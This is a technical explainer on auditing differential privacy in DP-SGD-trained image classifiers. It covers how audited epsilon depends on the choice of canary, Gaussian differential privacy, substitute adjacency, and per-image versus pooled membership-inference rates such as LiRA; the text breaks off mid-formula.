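# Worst-case and average-case data points in privacy audits of image classifiers trained with DP-SGD

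## Differential privacy, DP-SGD and how an audit estimates epsilon

A privacy audit measures how much a trained machine-learning model reveals about one of its training examples. Most audits test models trained with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits this leakage. The limit is expressed as a number called epsilon, and a smaller epsilon means a stricter limit. Neural networks are usually given this guarantee by training them with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Mathematical analysis of the training run gives an upper bound on epsilon, called the proven epsilon. An audit attacks the trained models and uses the attack's success to calculate a lower bound, called the audited epsilon.

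The audited epsilon depends heavily on which example the auditor attacks. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier with a proven epsilon of 10 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The audited epsilon was 0.47 when they attacked a photograph with a wrong label and 2.93 when they attacked an artificial image built to stand out from the training data. The network, training recipe and proven bound were the same in both cases.

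### What the guarantee limits

Take a randomised training algorithm M and two datasets D and D′ that are neighbours, meaning that they differ in one example. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, counted two sets of labelled images as neighbours if one image with its label was present in one set and absent from the other. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set E of possible outcomes,

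Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

An outcome is anything an observer could notice about the result of training, such as "the model gives this photograph a very low error". Adding or removing one training example can raise the probability of an outcome from p to at most e^ε·p + δ. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 3,000 at ε = 8 and 22,000 at ε = 10. δ is a small allowance for failure, usually 10⁻⁵ in image experiments and preferably below one over the number of training examples.

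The inequality must hold for every dataset and every extra example, including unrealistic ones, so a proven epsilon bounds the worst-case privacy loss and doesn't measure the loss for a typical photograph.

Papers define neighbouring datasets differently, which matters when comparing their epsilon values. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea) replaces an example instead of adding or removing one. Replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition, so the same training run can have up to roughly twice the epsilon under that definition.

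### One step of DP-SGD, and ten thousand of them

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly taking a small batch of examples, computing the gradient (the direction in which the network's parameters would have to move to increase its error on those examples), and moving the parameters a little the other way. DP-SGD changes what happens to the gradients in between. One step, as Abadi and colleagues set it out, goes like this:

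1. The trainer draws a batch by including each training example independently with some probability q. At q = 0.01, a given image takes part in about one step in a hundred.
2. For each example in the batch, the trainer computes a separate gradient.
3. The trainer clips each gradient: any gradient longer than a fixed length C shrinks to length C, and shorter ones stay as they are.
4. The trainer sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
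5. The trainer divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size and moves the parameters against it.

Because of clipping, any one image shifts the sum of gradients by at most C, and how well the noise hides a shift of that size depends only on σ. An image whose gradient is shorter than C shifts the sum by less, so the same noise hides it better. This is one reason why the choice of target matters in an audit.

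Each step therefore has its own small (ε, δ) guarantee, and thousands of these must be combined. The simplest rule is to add up the epsilons. Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversary Instantiation* that this gives totals far above 10,000 for accurate networks. A factor of e^10,000 is too large for the guarantee to rule anything out.

Abadi and colleagues found a much better way to add up the privacy loss over training steps. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability with the example and its probability without it, and it varies with the random noise. Their method, the moments accountant, tracks the distribution of this loss across steps instead of reducing each step to one (ε, δ) pair. With batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, the moments accountant gives an epsilon of 1.26. The strong composition theorem,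 the best general tool before it, gives 9.34 for the same algorithm and noise, so the improvement comes only from the proof.

Newer accountants compute the privacy loss numerically, and their bounds have very little slack. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) treats their output as exact up to rounding, because audits in which the attacker picks the whole training set come close to it. All of these proofs assume that the attacker sees the model after every update (every-step access), which is not the case in most deployments. The proven guarantee still holds when only the finished model is published (final-model access), but the true leakage may well be lower.

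### The audit as a guessing game

Differential privacy can be described equivalently as a game. Someone trains a model on either D or D′, and an attacker who knows both datasets has to guess which one was used. A small epsilon means that no attacker can do much better than chance. An auditor runs this game many times.

In the version that Nasr and colleagues used in 2021, the auditor first picks a dataset and one extra labelled image, the canary. The trainer then trains many models with the canary and many without it, each with fresh random noise. The auditor scores every model, typically by its loss on the canary, which measures how badly the model classifies that image. Training on an image tends to lower the loss on it, so the auditor sets a threshold and guesses that the canary was present whenever the loss falls below it.

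The auditor computes two error rates. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of models trained without the canary for which the auditor guesses "present". The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of models trained with the canary for which the auditor guesses "absent".

The step from error rates to epsilon is just the definition, rearranged. Let E be the event "the auditor guesses present". Its probability is 1 − FNR with the canary and FPR without it, so the guarantee requires 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Solving for epsilon gives

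ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR).

Using the event "the auditor guesses absent" instead gives the mirror image,

ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR),

and the auditor reports whichever is larger. If an attack succeeds this often, no smaller epsilon can be true. The bound runs in one direction only: a weak attack produces a low number whether or not the model leaks. An audited epsilon well above the proven one, on the other hand, points to a mistake in the proof or the code.

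Nasr and colleagues ran this kind of audit in 2021 with a randomly drawn CIFAR-10 image as the canary and a proven epsilon of 4. The attack detected the image in 1.7% of the models trained on it and raised a false alarm in 0.2% of the others. Putting those rates directly into the formula gives an epsilon of about 2.1, but the paper reports 0.31.

### What a finite number of models can certify

The estimate falls from 2.1 to 0.31 after a correction for chance. A false positive rate of 0.2% over 1,000 models means two false alarms, and chance could easily have produced five. Auditors therefore replace each measured rate with a Clopper–Pearson bound, the most pessimistic rate that is still reasonably compatible with the counts. If both rates come from 1,000 models, the 1.7% drops to about 0.99% and the 0.2% rises to about 0.72%. The logarithm of their ratio is about 0.32, close to the published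 0.31. The value for this average-case point is therefore low partly because the experiment could not have certified much more from so few detections. Modi and colleagues show the same limitation more generally. Eleven detections against one false alarm give a raw estimate of about 2.4, but after the correction they certify nothing for any practical number of models.

The correction also puts a ceiling on what even a flawless attack can show. Suppose the auditor trains n models per side and never errs. The true error rate p could still be above zero, and the 95% bound, which splits its 5% evenly between the two error rates, is the p at which a run of n correct guesses would have probability 0.025:

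(1 − p)^n = 0.025.

For n = 1,000 this gives p = 0.00368, and ln((1 − p)/p) is 5.60. Nasr and colleagues state this limit for their 2021 experiments. Jagielski and colleagues used 500 models per side and 99% confidence, so (1 − p)^500 = 0.005, p = 0.0105 and the ceiling is 4.54. An audited epsilon of 4.5 from that design would be about the highest result possible, and could not show whether the true value is 5 or 50.

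Training more models raises the largest epsilon an audit can certify only slowly, because that ceiling grows with the logarithm of n. Certifying an epsilon of 8 would take about 11,000 flawless guesses per side, and an epsilon of 10 about 81,000. An attacker cannot guess flawlessly against a correctly implemented algorithm with those guarantees, so a real audit would need even more guesses. The 2021 experiments by Nasr and colleagues with randomly drawn examples took 3,000 GPU-hours at 1,000 trials per setting.

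### Trade-off curves and Gaussian differential privacy

One way around this problem starts with the attack's threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes privacy with a trade-off function, a curve that gives the lowest false negative rate any attack can reach at each false positive rate. A higher curve means more privacy. A single (ε, δ) pair gives only straight-line lower bounds on this curve, and for a mechanism that adds Gaussian noise, those lines touch the curve only at extreme error rates.

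One family of curves fits DP-SGD particularly well. Imagine that the attacker sees a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 if the canary was absent and on μ if it was present, both with standard deviation 1. A mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if guessing the canary's presence is at least as hard as this. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the trade-off curve is

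FNR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ).

DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of clipped gradients. If an example takes part in every step, it shifts each sum by at most C, so each step is exactly 1/σ-Gaussian differentially private. The privacy parameters of the steps combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives μ = √T/σ for T steps. This formula is not exact when batches are sampled at random.

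Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically non-private, since at 3 an attacker can hold both error rates to 7%. Practitioners have less intuition for μ than for epsilon. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) proposes conversions between the two scales that match the success of a strong membership inference attack, which guesses whether an example was in the training set.

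For an auditor the useful part is that one point on the curve fixes the whole of it. Inverting the formula and inserting the Clopper–Pearson upper bounds for both error rates gives a lower bound on μ:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

The audited epsilon is then the ε that solves

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

at the chosen δ.

Converting an attack's error rates directly to epsilon can give a value far below the true one. At δ = 10⁻⁵, an epsilon of 10 corresponds almost exactly to μ = 2. The best possible attack, with its threshold halfway between the two bell curves, then has false alarm and miss rates of 16% each. Converting those rates directly gives an epsilon of 1.67, even with unlimited models. To get 10 from the direct formula, the auditor would need a threshold so far out that false alarms happen in about one in a billion models and detections in about three in 100,000, which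 is too rare to measure with any feasible number of models.

With 1,000 models per side and the halfway threshold, the auditor sees about 159 errors on each side, and the upper confidence bound on each error rate is 18.3%. Converting these bounds directly gives a lower bound on epsilon of about 1.5, or roughly 3 with stricter thresholds. With the same 159 errors, the Gaussian formulas give μ ≥ 1.81 and an epsilon of at least 8.8. Knowing the shape of the curve lets the auditor use common errors, which a modest experiment can count, to infer how often the rare events that determine epsilon occur. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes et al., 2023) found that 1,000 observations sufficed for a tight audit with the Gaussian curve, compared with 100 million without it.

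All of this depends on the curve being Gaussian, and the evidence for that is good for the proven curve of DP-SGD. Gomez and colleagues took the settings of a published large-scale image classifier and measured how far each kind of summary differs from the exact curve, as a shift in error rates. The Gaussian summary was off by 0.1% and the usual (ε, δ) pair by about 22%. In that setting, an attacker with a 10% false positive rate can detect at most 61% of members, while the (ε, δ) pair alone gives an upper bound of 99.95%.

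But the proven curve applies to an attacker who sees every training step and uses a worst-case point. An audit that scores finished models by their loss on a particular image has its own curve, and no theorem shows that this curve is Gaussian.

### Two shortcuts that inflate audited values

Many published audits depart from the careful procedure in two ways, and Modi and colleagues go through both in detail.

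An audit can overstate epsilon if it chooses the threshold on the same models that supply the estimate. The auditor tries every threshold, computes a lower bound on epsilon for each and reports the largest. Each bound is valid 95% of the time, but the largest is the most likely to be inflated by chance, so the 95% no longer applies to it. To avoid this, the auditor can choose the threshold on one set of models and count errors on another, or widen each confidence interval to allow for the number of thresholds tried (a Bonferroni correction). Nasr and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that choosing a threshold on the same data is "technically not valid", but noted that the practice had become common and followed it. They had a partial defence, because every threshold gives about the same answer when the trade-off curve between false positive and false negative rates is Gaussian and observations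 are plentiful. That defence is much weaker with a few hundred models and a curve of unknown shape.

The other shortcut is to apply the Gaussian formulas to a curve that is not Gaussian, which can greatly overstate epsilon. In randomised response, a survey technique, a respondent gives the true yes-or-no answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, for an epsilon of 1. An attacker who believes the answer has false positive and false negative rates of 27%, and direct conversion of these rates correctly gives 1. The Gaussian formulas convert the same rates to μ = 1.23 and, at δ = 10⁻⁵, an epsilon of about 5.6. This estimate is too high because the formulas assume rare, highly revealing outcomes that randomised response never produces.

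DP-SGD is much closer to Gaussian than a coin flip is, but Modi and colleagues prove that two of its ordinary features keep it from being exactly Gaussian. When a canary enters a batch only half the time, the attacker has to tell a bell curve centred on 0 from an even mixture of that curve and one centred on 1. No value of μ reproduces the resulting trade-off. The same mixture can arise when a mechanism runs in two stages and publishes only the last output, as under final-model access. The Gaussian shape is usually justified by a central limit theorem for many composed steps, but its proof relies on intermediate outputs, which an auditor with only the final model does not have.

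The extrapolation can also underestimate epsilon. In the mixture example, the true epsilon at δ = 10⁻⁵ is about 3.5, but the Gaussian formulas applied at a threshold midway between the two centres give about 2.0. An auditor who doesn't know the curve cannot tell whether the extrapolated value is too high or too low, so it is an estimate rather than a certified lower bound.

Modi and colleagues also show what the shortcuts are worth in practice. They trained 500 models with a blank image as the canary and 500 without it, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, at a proven epsilon of 10. The same 1,000 models then gave these audited values, depending only on the statistics:

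| | Threshold chosen on the same models | Threshold chosen on separate models (25%, 50%, 75% set aside for the choice) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian formulas | 4.01 | 1.86, 2.31, 2.87 |
| Direct conversion | 1.44 | 0.13, 0.89, 1.16 |

The true leakage of the blank image could be higher than any of these estimates, so 0.13 is not necessarily more accurate than 4.01. Setting models aside removes luck, but it also lowers the estimate by leaving fewer models to compute it from. Direct conversion wastes information when the curve is nearly Gaussian. The experiment establishes a lower bound of around 1 without the shortcuts, and any higher figure rests on assumptions.

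The values of 0.47 and 2.93 for the two CIFAR-10 images come from 200 models per side with both shortcuts applied. The difference between them is informative because both were computed the same way, but neither is a certified bound or comparable to a figure that another team computed without the shortcuts.

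## What makes a data point worst-case

Modi and colleagues measured an epsilon of 0.47 by attacking one CIFAR-10 image and 2.93 by attacking another. Both are lower-bound estimates of the training algorithm's true epsilon, which is a maximum over all possible attacks. Attacking a different image is a different attack, and neither estimate has to be close to the maximum.

### Epsilon as a maximum

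Take a dataset D, an example z that may or may not join it, and a test E, the event on which the auditor guesses "present". The definition of differential privacy requires epsilon to be at least

L(D, z, E) = ln( (Pr[M(D ∪ {z}) ∈ E] − δ) / Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ),

and the true epsilon is the largest value this expression can take:

ε* = max over D, max over z, max over E of L(D, z, E).

The maximum also includes the version with D and D ∪ {z} swapped. A proven epsilon is an upper bound on ε*. An auditor evaluates L for a few combinations, usually by fixing D (for example, the CIFAR-10 training images), picking one z and varying only the test, such as by moving a threshold on the loss. No combination gives a value above ε*, so apart from sampling error the audited epsilon is a valid lower bound whichever example the auditor picks, though a poor choice of z makes it low. An auditor who uses an average-case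 point doesn't try to find the z that maximizes L.

Auditors rarely search extensively for the worst-case data point z, because they must train separate models for each candidate. Each audit job run by Modi and colleagues used 5 to 20 GPUs for 5 to 30 hours. An auditor who tried fifty images and reported the best one would also have to correct for that selection, as when choosing the best threshold. Most auditors therefore choose one image using a rule of thumb about what strongly affects a model.

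The threat model determines what the maxima range over. If the attacker sees only the finished model, E must be an event about that model. If the attacker can contribute images but cannot modify gradients, z must be an image. Each restriction gives a smaller maximum and its own worst-case point. Trainers have some control over the threat model. Modi and colleagues point out that a trainer who computes all gradients in-house and publishes no checkpoints rules out both canary gradients and access to every training step.

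The dataset matters too, at least when the canary is an image. With the same proven epsilon of 10, the same number of models and the same statistics, Modi and colleagues measured an epsilon of 0.47 for a mislabelled CIFAR-10 image and 2.45 for a mislabelled MNIST digit. A likely reason is that a wrong label stands out more among digits, which their network classified with 98.6% accuracy, than among photographs, where it reached 71.4%. Using a fixed dataset can weaken the audit even when the auditor sets the gradient by hand. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) uses such canary gradients and notes that they give a detectable signal but not necessarily a worst-case pair of datasets.

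### Five kinds of point, and what the proof covers

Auditors have used the following kinds of point, and papers apply words like "worst-case" to several of them:

- A random image from the data distribution, with its correct label. This is the average-case point.
- A natural outlier, meaning a real and correctly labelled image that is unusual for the model. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, look for one by training a reference model without privacy and taking the image on which it is least confident.
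- A mislabelled image. The wrong label can be random, or the auditor can try every label and keep the one that changes the image's gradient most.
- An optimised image, whose pixels the auditor sets so that the image is easy to detect. The artificial image with the audited value of 2.93 is of this general type.
- A chosen gradient, with no image behind it. Nasr and colleagues put the whole length C into a single coordinate of the gradient in their 2023 audits and left the other coordinates at zero.

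The privacy proof for DP-SGD covers all of these data points because it uses only the fact that each example's clipped gradient has length at most C. The gradient can come from an image or be chosen directly by an auditor, and it can change from step to step in response to the models seen so far. The proven epsilon is close to the true one if the attacker sees every step and the auditor chooses a gradient that has length C whenever the canary is in the batch. It is also a valid upper bound for the four kinds of image, but Modi and colleagues caution that it may overstate the leakage when an attacker cannot set gradients.

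Two ways of strengthening a canary fall outside the proof. An auditor could optimise an image against the exact gradients of the training batch, but the attacker in the proof never sees gradients without noise. Nasr and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the batch's gradients from separate images drawn from the same distribution. An auditor could also insert several canaries and test for them together, but this measures the privacy of a group, which is weaker than the privacy of one example. Modi and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect the epsilon for k canaries to be about k times as large as for one, but no formal rule converts the group's epsilon back into a value for one example.

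### How gradient length sets the leakage

The formula μ = √T/σ, for training without random sampling of batches, assumes that the canary's gradient has the full length C at every step. Suppose instead that its clipped gradient at step t has length a_t·C, where a_t is between 0 and 1. An attacker who knows all the other examples and sees every model can compute their gradients, subtract them from the noisy sum and measure what is left along the canary's direction. Measured in units of the noise, the canary shifts this result by a_t/σ instead of 1/σ, so the whole run gives

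μ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_T²) / σ.

If training runs for 100 steps with σ = 10, a point whose gradient is clipped at every step has a_t = 1 each time, so μ = √100/10 = 1. Another point might have a_t = 1 for the first 10 steps and 0.1 for the other 90, once the network has learned to classify it. The sum of squares is then 10 + 90 · 0.01 = 10.9, and μ = 3.30/10 = 0.33. The table converts these values to epsilon with the Gaussian formula and adds two other cases. Its last column shows how often the best possible attacker would correctly guess whether the canary was present, if it were present half the time.

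| Gradient length as a share of C | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every step | 1.00 | 4.38 | 69% |
| 0.5 at every step | 0.50 | 1.99 | 60% |
| 1 for 10 steps, 0.1 for 90 steps | 0.33 | 1.26 | 57% |
| 0.1 at every step | 0.10 | 0.34 | 52% |

Because the gradient lengths are squared before they are summed, the ten full-length steps supply 10 of the 10.9 and the other ninety supply only 0.9. The proven epsilon of this run is 4.38, while a perfect audit of the point with mostly short gradients would give 1.26. The gap does not come from a weak attack or a loose proof, and training more models would not close it. The trainer has to state 4.38 because the definition allows a canary with a full-length gradient at every step, and 1.26 would be a limit for this image only.

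The calculation treats the gradient lengths as fixed in advance, while in practice an image's gradient depends on the current model and therefore on the noise from earlier steps. It also leaves out the random choice of batches.

The length of an image's gradient depends mostly on how far the model's prediction is from the image's label. Once the model confidently predicts the label, the gradient is short. A wrong label keeps the error high for longer, so the gradient stays long too.

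The clipping length C also matters. Pradhan and colleagues varied C in audits of a fine-tuned image classifier, with every example in every batch. As C increased, their optimised images and natural outliers became harder to detect, while chosen gradients and mislabelled images were less affected. This fits the formula, because the noise has standard deviation σC and so grows with C. An image's clipped gradient stops growing once C exceeds its unclipped length, after which a_t falls. A chosen gradient always has length C, so its a_t stays at 1.

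### Why length is not everything

The attacker in this calculation had a large advantage because it could subtract every other example's gradient. The definition of differential privacy allows this, since its attacker knows both datasets. Actual audits often don't subtract the other gradients. In 2023, for example, Nasr and colleagues scored each step with the dot product of the noisy gradient sum and the canary's gradient, leaving the other examples in the sum. An attacker who has only the final model cannot subtract the other gradients at all, because they depend on intermediate models the attacker never saw.

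For such an attacker, the other gradients act as additional noise. Suppose the batch contains B other images, and that their gradients vary along the canary's direction with standard deviation s·C. If the attacker knows the average gradient but not the individual ones, and the sum of the others is roughly Gaussian, then a single step gives

μ_t = a_t / √(σ² + B·s²).

With σ = 10, B = 1,000 and a canary whose gradient has full length, μ_t is 0.053 in a direction where ordinary gradients vary a lot (s = 0.5). It is 0.0999 in a direction where they hardly vary (s = 0.01), practically the same as with subtraction. Two canaries with gradients of the same length can therefore differ by almost a factor of two in μ_t.

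Nasr and colleagues wanted the canary's gradient to be orthogonal to the other gradients in the batch so that its contribution would be easier to distinguish. A typical photograph of a dog tends to have a gradient similar to those of other dog photographs, so its contribution is hard to separate from theirs. The gradient of a strange image, or a gradient confined to one coordinate, is more likely to point in a direction that few others share.

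Azize and Basu (2025), in *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others*, worked out the general version of this for a simpler algorithm that publishes the average of n data points, each with d coordinates. In their game, someone draws a fresh dataset from a known distribution and, half the time, replaces a random data point with a fixed target z. The attacker sees only the average and has to guess whether z is in it. When n and d are both large, the best possible attack has exactly the Gaussian trade-off curve with μ = √m, where

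m = (1/n) · Σ_j (z_j − x̄_j)² / s_j².

Here x̄_j and s_j are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate j across the distribution. The sum is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the target from the centre of the data, which is the ordinary squared distance with each coordinate measured in units of its own standard deviation. A target that is slightly off in a coordinate that varies little across the data can be easier to detect than one that is far off in a coordinate that varies widely.

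For a target drawn at random, m averages d/n, but it can be well above or below that for particular targets. Azize and Basu simulated the game with n = 1,000, d = 5,000 and coordinates that were either 0 or 1. Their easiest target to detect had the rarer value in every coordinate, and their hardest had the more common value. The attack was much better at telling whether the easiest target was in the data, and its error rates matched the predicted curves.

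Suppose every coordinate is 1 with probability 0.25. The formula then gives m = 15 for the easiest target, an average of 5 for a random one and 1.67 for the hardest. With the same algorithm and amount of data in all three cases, the best attack is right 97% of the time on the easiest target, 87% on a target with m = 5 and 74% on the hardest.

Gaussian noise on the published average adds its own variance to each s_j², which lowers m for every target, and most for targets that stood out in coordinates with little spread. If the noise is much larger than the natural spread, all coordinates count about equally and only the target's distance from the centre matters, much as in the earlier calculation with lengths. If the spread is larger than the noise, direction matters more. In the DP-SGD example above, this depends on how σ² compares with B·s².

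A step of DP-SGD also releases a noisy average, in this case of clipped gradients, so Azize and Basu recommend choosing canaries whose gradients have a large estimated Mahalanobis distance. They argue that their theorem explains why the single-coordinate gradients used by Nasr and colleagues work so well. By the same reasoning, the best test corrects the dot product for the spread of the data, and an attack with this correction did better than the plain dot product in their experiments.

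The theorem does not strictly apply to neural networks because it assumes independent coordinates and a known distribution. A network's gradients are correlated across parameters, and their distribution changes during training and has to be estimated from reference examples. The theorem is therefore more useful for choosing canaries than for predicting the audited epsilon.

The Mahalanobis distance also shows that whether an image is worst-case depends on the rest of the dataset. Removing the most exposed examples leaves other examples exposed, an effect known as the privacy onion. Azize and Basu's explanation is that the data varies less without the outliers, so each remaining point is further from the centre relative to that variation. If the variance halved in every coordinate while the centre and n stayed the same, m would double for every remaining point.

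### Adding an example or replacing one

So far the attacker has compared a model trained with an example to one trained without it. Some attackers already know that a person's record is in the training data and want to find out what it contains, such as its label. For them, the two datasets being compared are the same size and differ in one record. Researchers call this substitute adjacency. Most published epsilons for DP-SGD use add/remove adjacency instead.

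Replacing an example can move the sum of gradients further than adding one. If the original's clipped gradient has length a·C and the replacement's has length a′·C, and the angle between them is θ, the two sums differ by a vector of length

C · √(a² + a′² − 2·a·a′·cos θ).

The difference between two clipped gradients of length C has length 0 if they point the same way, 1.41·C if they are at right angles and 2C if they are opposite. In the run with 100 steps and σ = 10, an opposite pair at every step gives μ = 2 and an epsilon of 10.0, compared with 4.38 for adding a single example. A pair at right angles at every step gives μ = 1.41 and an epsilon of about 6.6. The worst case under substitute adjacency is therefore a pair of examples, and two examples that are each easy to detect can be hard to tell apart if their gradients are similar.

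The rule of thumb that replacement doubles epsilon comes from a theorem that also increases δ. In this example, the theorem would give an epsilon of 8.76 at a δ of about 8 × 10⁻⁴, 80 times the original δ. If δ stays at 10⁻⁵, epsilon increases by a factor of 2.3. Pradhan and colleagues found that in DP-SGD with random batches, too, the epsilon for replacement can be more than double the add/remove value, especially with high sampling rates and little noise.

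They then tested whether an attacker could exploit the difference. In the most favourable case, the target's gradient had length C, its replacement had the exact opposite gradient, and all other examples contributed nothing. The attacker saw only the sum of the noisy gradients. With 25,000 runs in each of three repeats, the audited epsilon was above the add/remove bound and close to the substitution bound.

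Their more realistic test used an image classifier that had already learned from a large public dataset. They retrained only its last layer, on 500 CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker saw only the current model. Each repeat used 2,500 models, half of them with the original example and half with its replacement. The replacements were of several kinds:

- a pair of opposite gradients in the parameter that changed least during ordinary training,
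- an optimised image,
- the original image with a different label,
- a real image from a held-out set.

For the images, the auditor looked for a replacement whose gradient pointed as far as possible from the original's, in line with the formula for the difference.

The gradient pair gave the highest audited values, above the add/remove bound. All the image canaries also exceeded that bound at high sampling rates. These canaries did worse at low sampling rates and late in training, while gradients that kept a constant direction and full length were the most robust. The image results may not apply to larger training problems, since this test had only 768 trainable parameters. When Pradhan and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on purchase records instead of images, the data canaries no longer exceeded the add/remove bound, but the gradient pair still did.

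These results do not violate the add/remove guarantee, which does not cover replacing one example with another at the same epsilon. An audited epsilon above the proven one is therefore not always a sign of a bug, because the auditor may have replaced an example while the trainer's accounting assumed addition or removal. Standard DP-SGD libraries such as Opacus assume add/remove adjacency, so a trainer who relies on their reported epsilon to protect the label of a known participant will overestimate the protection.

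## Leakage averaged over a dataset and leakage of one image

Researchers use "average-case" for two different measurements. In a single-image audit, the auditor runs the guessing game over many trained models with one ordinary image as the canary, as Nasr and colleagues did in 2021. In a pooled evaluation, the auditor trains one or a few models, attacks every image in the dataset, and computes one false positive rate and one true positive rate (TPR, the share of training images that the attack identifies, or 1 − FNR) from all the guesses.

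Pooling guesses across images requires training far fewer models. One model trained on half of CIFAR-10 yields 50,000 guesses, while a single-image audit gets one guess per model. Most tests of membership inference attacks and defences therefore use pooled guesses, although only the single-image audit estimates the quantity that differential privacy bounds for that image.

### What each error rate averages over

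In the definition of differential privacy, the dataset and the extra example are fixed and only the training run is random, so an image's false positive rate is the share of training runs without that image in which the attacker wrongly flags it as a member. A pooled false positive rate is the share of images outside the training set that the attacker wrongly flags, often on a single model. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that the definition does not average over images.

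*How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?* (Azize and Basu, 2024) describes the difference using two games. In both, the attacker faces a new model in every round. The target stays the same across rounds in the per-datum game but changes each round in the average-datum game.

The two kinds of rate have a simple relationship. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, prove that for any single threshold τ on the attack's score,

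FPR(τ) = average over images x of FPR_x(τ), and TPR(τ) = average over images x of TPR_x(τ).

If training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, then TPR_x ≤ e^ε · FPR_x + δ for every image x, and averaging both sides gives the same inequality for the pooled rates. A pooled attack whose rates violate this inequality therefore shows that the claimed ε is too small. But a failed pooled attack gives little information about any particular image, because one fully exposed image among 50,000 barely changes the average.

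### LiRA and the low false positive rate

The standard attack for both measurements is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). Simpler attacks apply the same loss threshold to every image. But a clear photograph of a ship has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, and an ambiguous one can have a high loss even after training. LiRA accounts for these differences by calibrating its test to each image.

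The attacker first trains a set of shadow models, which are stand-ins for the target model, on random subsets of similar data, so that each image is in half of the subsets. For an image x, the attacker records each shadow model's confidence p in the correct label and converts it to φ = ln(p / (1 − p)), because these values follow a bell curve much more closely than the confidences or the losses do. The attacker then fits one Gaussian to the values from models that trained on x and another to the values from models that did not. Finally, the attacker queries the target model and computes

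Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²),

which is the likelihood of the observed value if x was in the training set, divided by its likelihood if x was not. A high Λ points to membership.

Suppose the target model gives an image 98% confidence, so φ = 3.89, and all the Gaussians have standard deviation 1. If the image is hard, with μ_out = 1 and μ_in = 4, Λ is about 65, which is strong evidence of membership. If it is easy, with μ_out = 6 and μ_in = 6.5, Λ is about 0.3, which is mild evidence against membership.

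Fitting Gaussians also reduces the number of shadow models needed. An attack that only counts how many of its N shadow models fall beyond a threshold cannot target a false positive rate below 1/N, or 0.4% with 256 models, while a fitted curve extends further into the tail. An offline version of LiRA needs less compute because it fits only the Gaussian for models trained without the target image, so the attacker need not train new models for each target. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower than the online version's at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

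*Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) reports that RMIA, a newer attack, works better than LiRA with few shadow models and matches it with many. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack at extremely low false positive rates when the attacker can only query the model.

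Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers report results. Earlier papers gave an attack's accuracy over equal numbers of members and non-members. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, thresholding the loss reached about 60% accuracy, but only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack's membership predictions were most confident, were members. They therefore proposed reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The loss attack scored 0.0% on that measure and LiRA scored 8.4%, although their accuracies were close (59.4% and 63.8%).

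This became the usual measure, but it still pools over images, and a pooled false positive rate of 0.1% doesn't mean 0.1% for each image. Suppose that 10% of images are exposed, with member and non-member bell curves three standard deviations apart, and that the other 90% leak nothing. With a single threshold on Λ, all the false positives come from the exposed images, which each have a false positive rate of 1%. The attack detects 75% of the exposed images when they are members, for a pooled TPR of 7.5%. If every image had its own threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would detect 46% of the exposed images and the average TPR would be 4.7%. The pooled figure overstates the average risk and greatly understates the risk to the exposed images.

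Jälkö and colleagues observed the overstatement on image and tabular data when they compared pooled LiRA scores with true per-image averages from 4,096 shadow models. They correct it by rescaling each image's scores, using their mean and standard deviation among models that didn't train on that image, so that one threshold gives every image about the same false positive rate. The corrected result is still an average over images.

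### Name and shame

Evaluating attacks at low false positive rates was meant to catch those that succeed against only a few people. Aerni and colleagues show with a thought experiment that pooling attack results across a dataset can still hide the complete exposure of one person's membership. Their "name and shame" mechanism outputs 1 if a particular person's record x̂ is in the training set and 0 otherwise, ignoring all other data.

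For x̂, an attacker who reads the output has a TPR of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. For every other record the output carries no information, so the attacker flags members and non-members at the same rate α. Averaging over all |D| records, members and non-members together, gives

TPR = 1/|D| + (1 − 1/|D|) · α and FPR = (1 − 1/|D|) · α,

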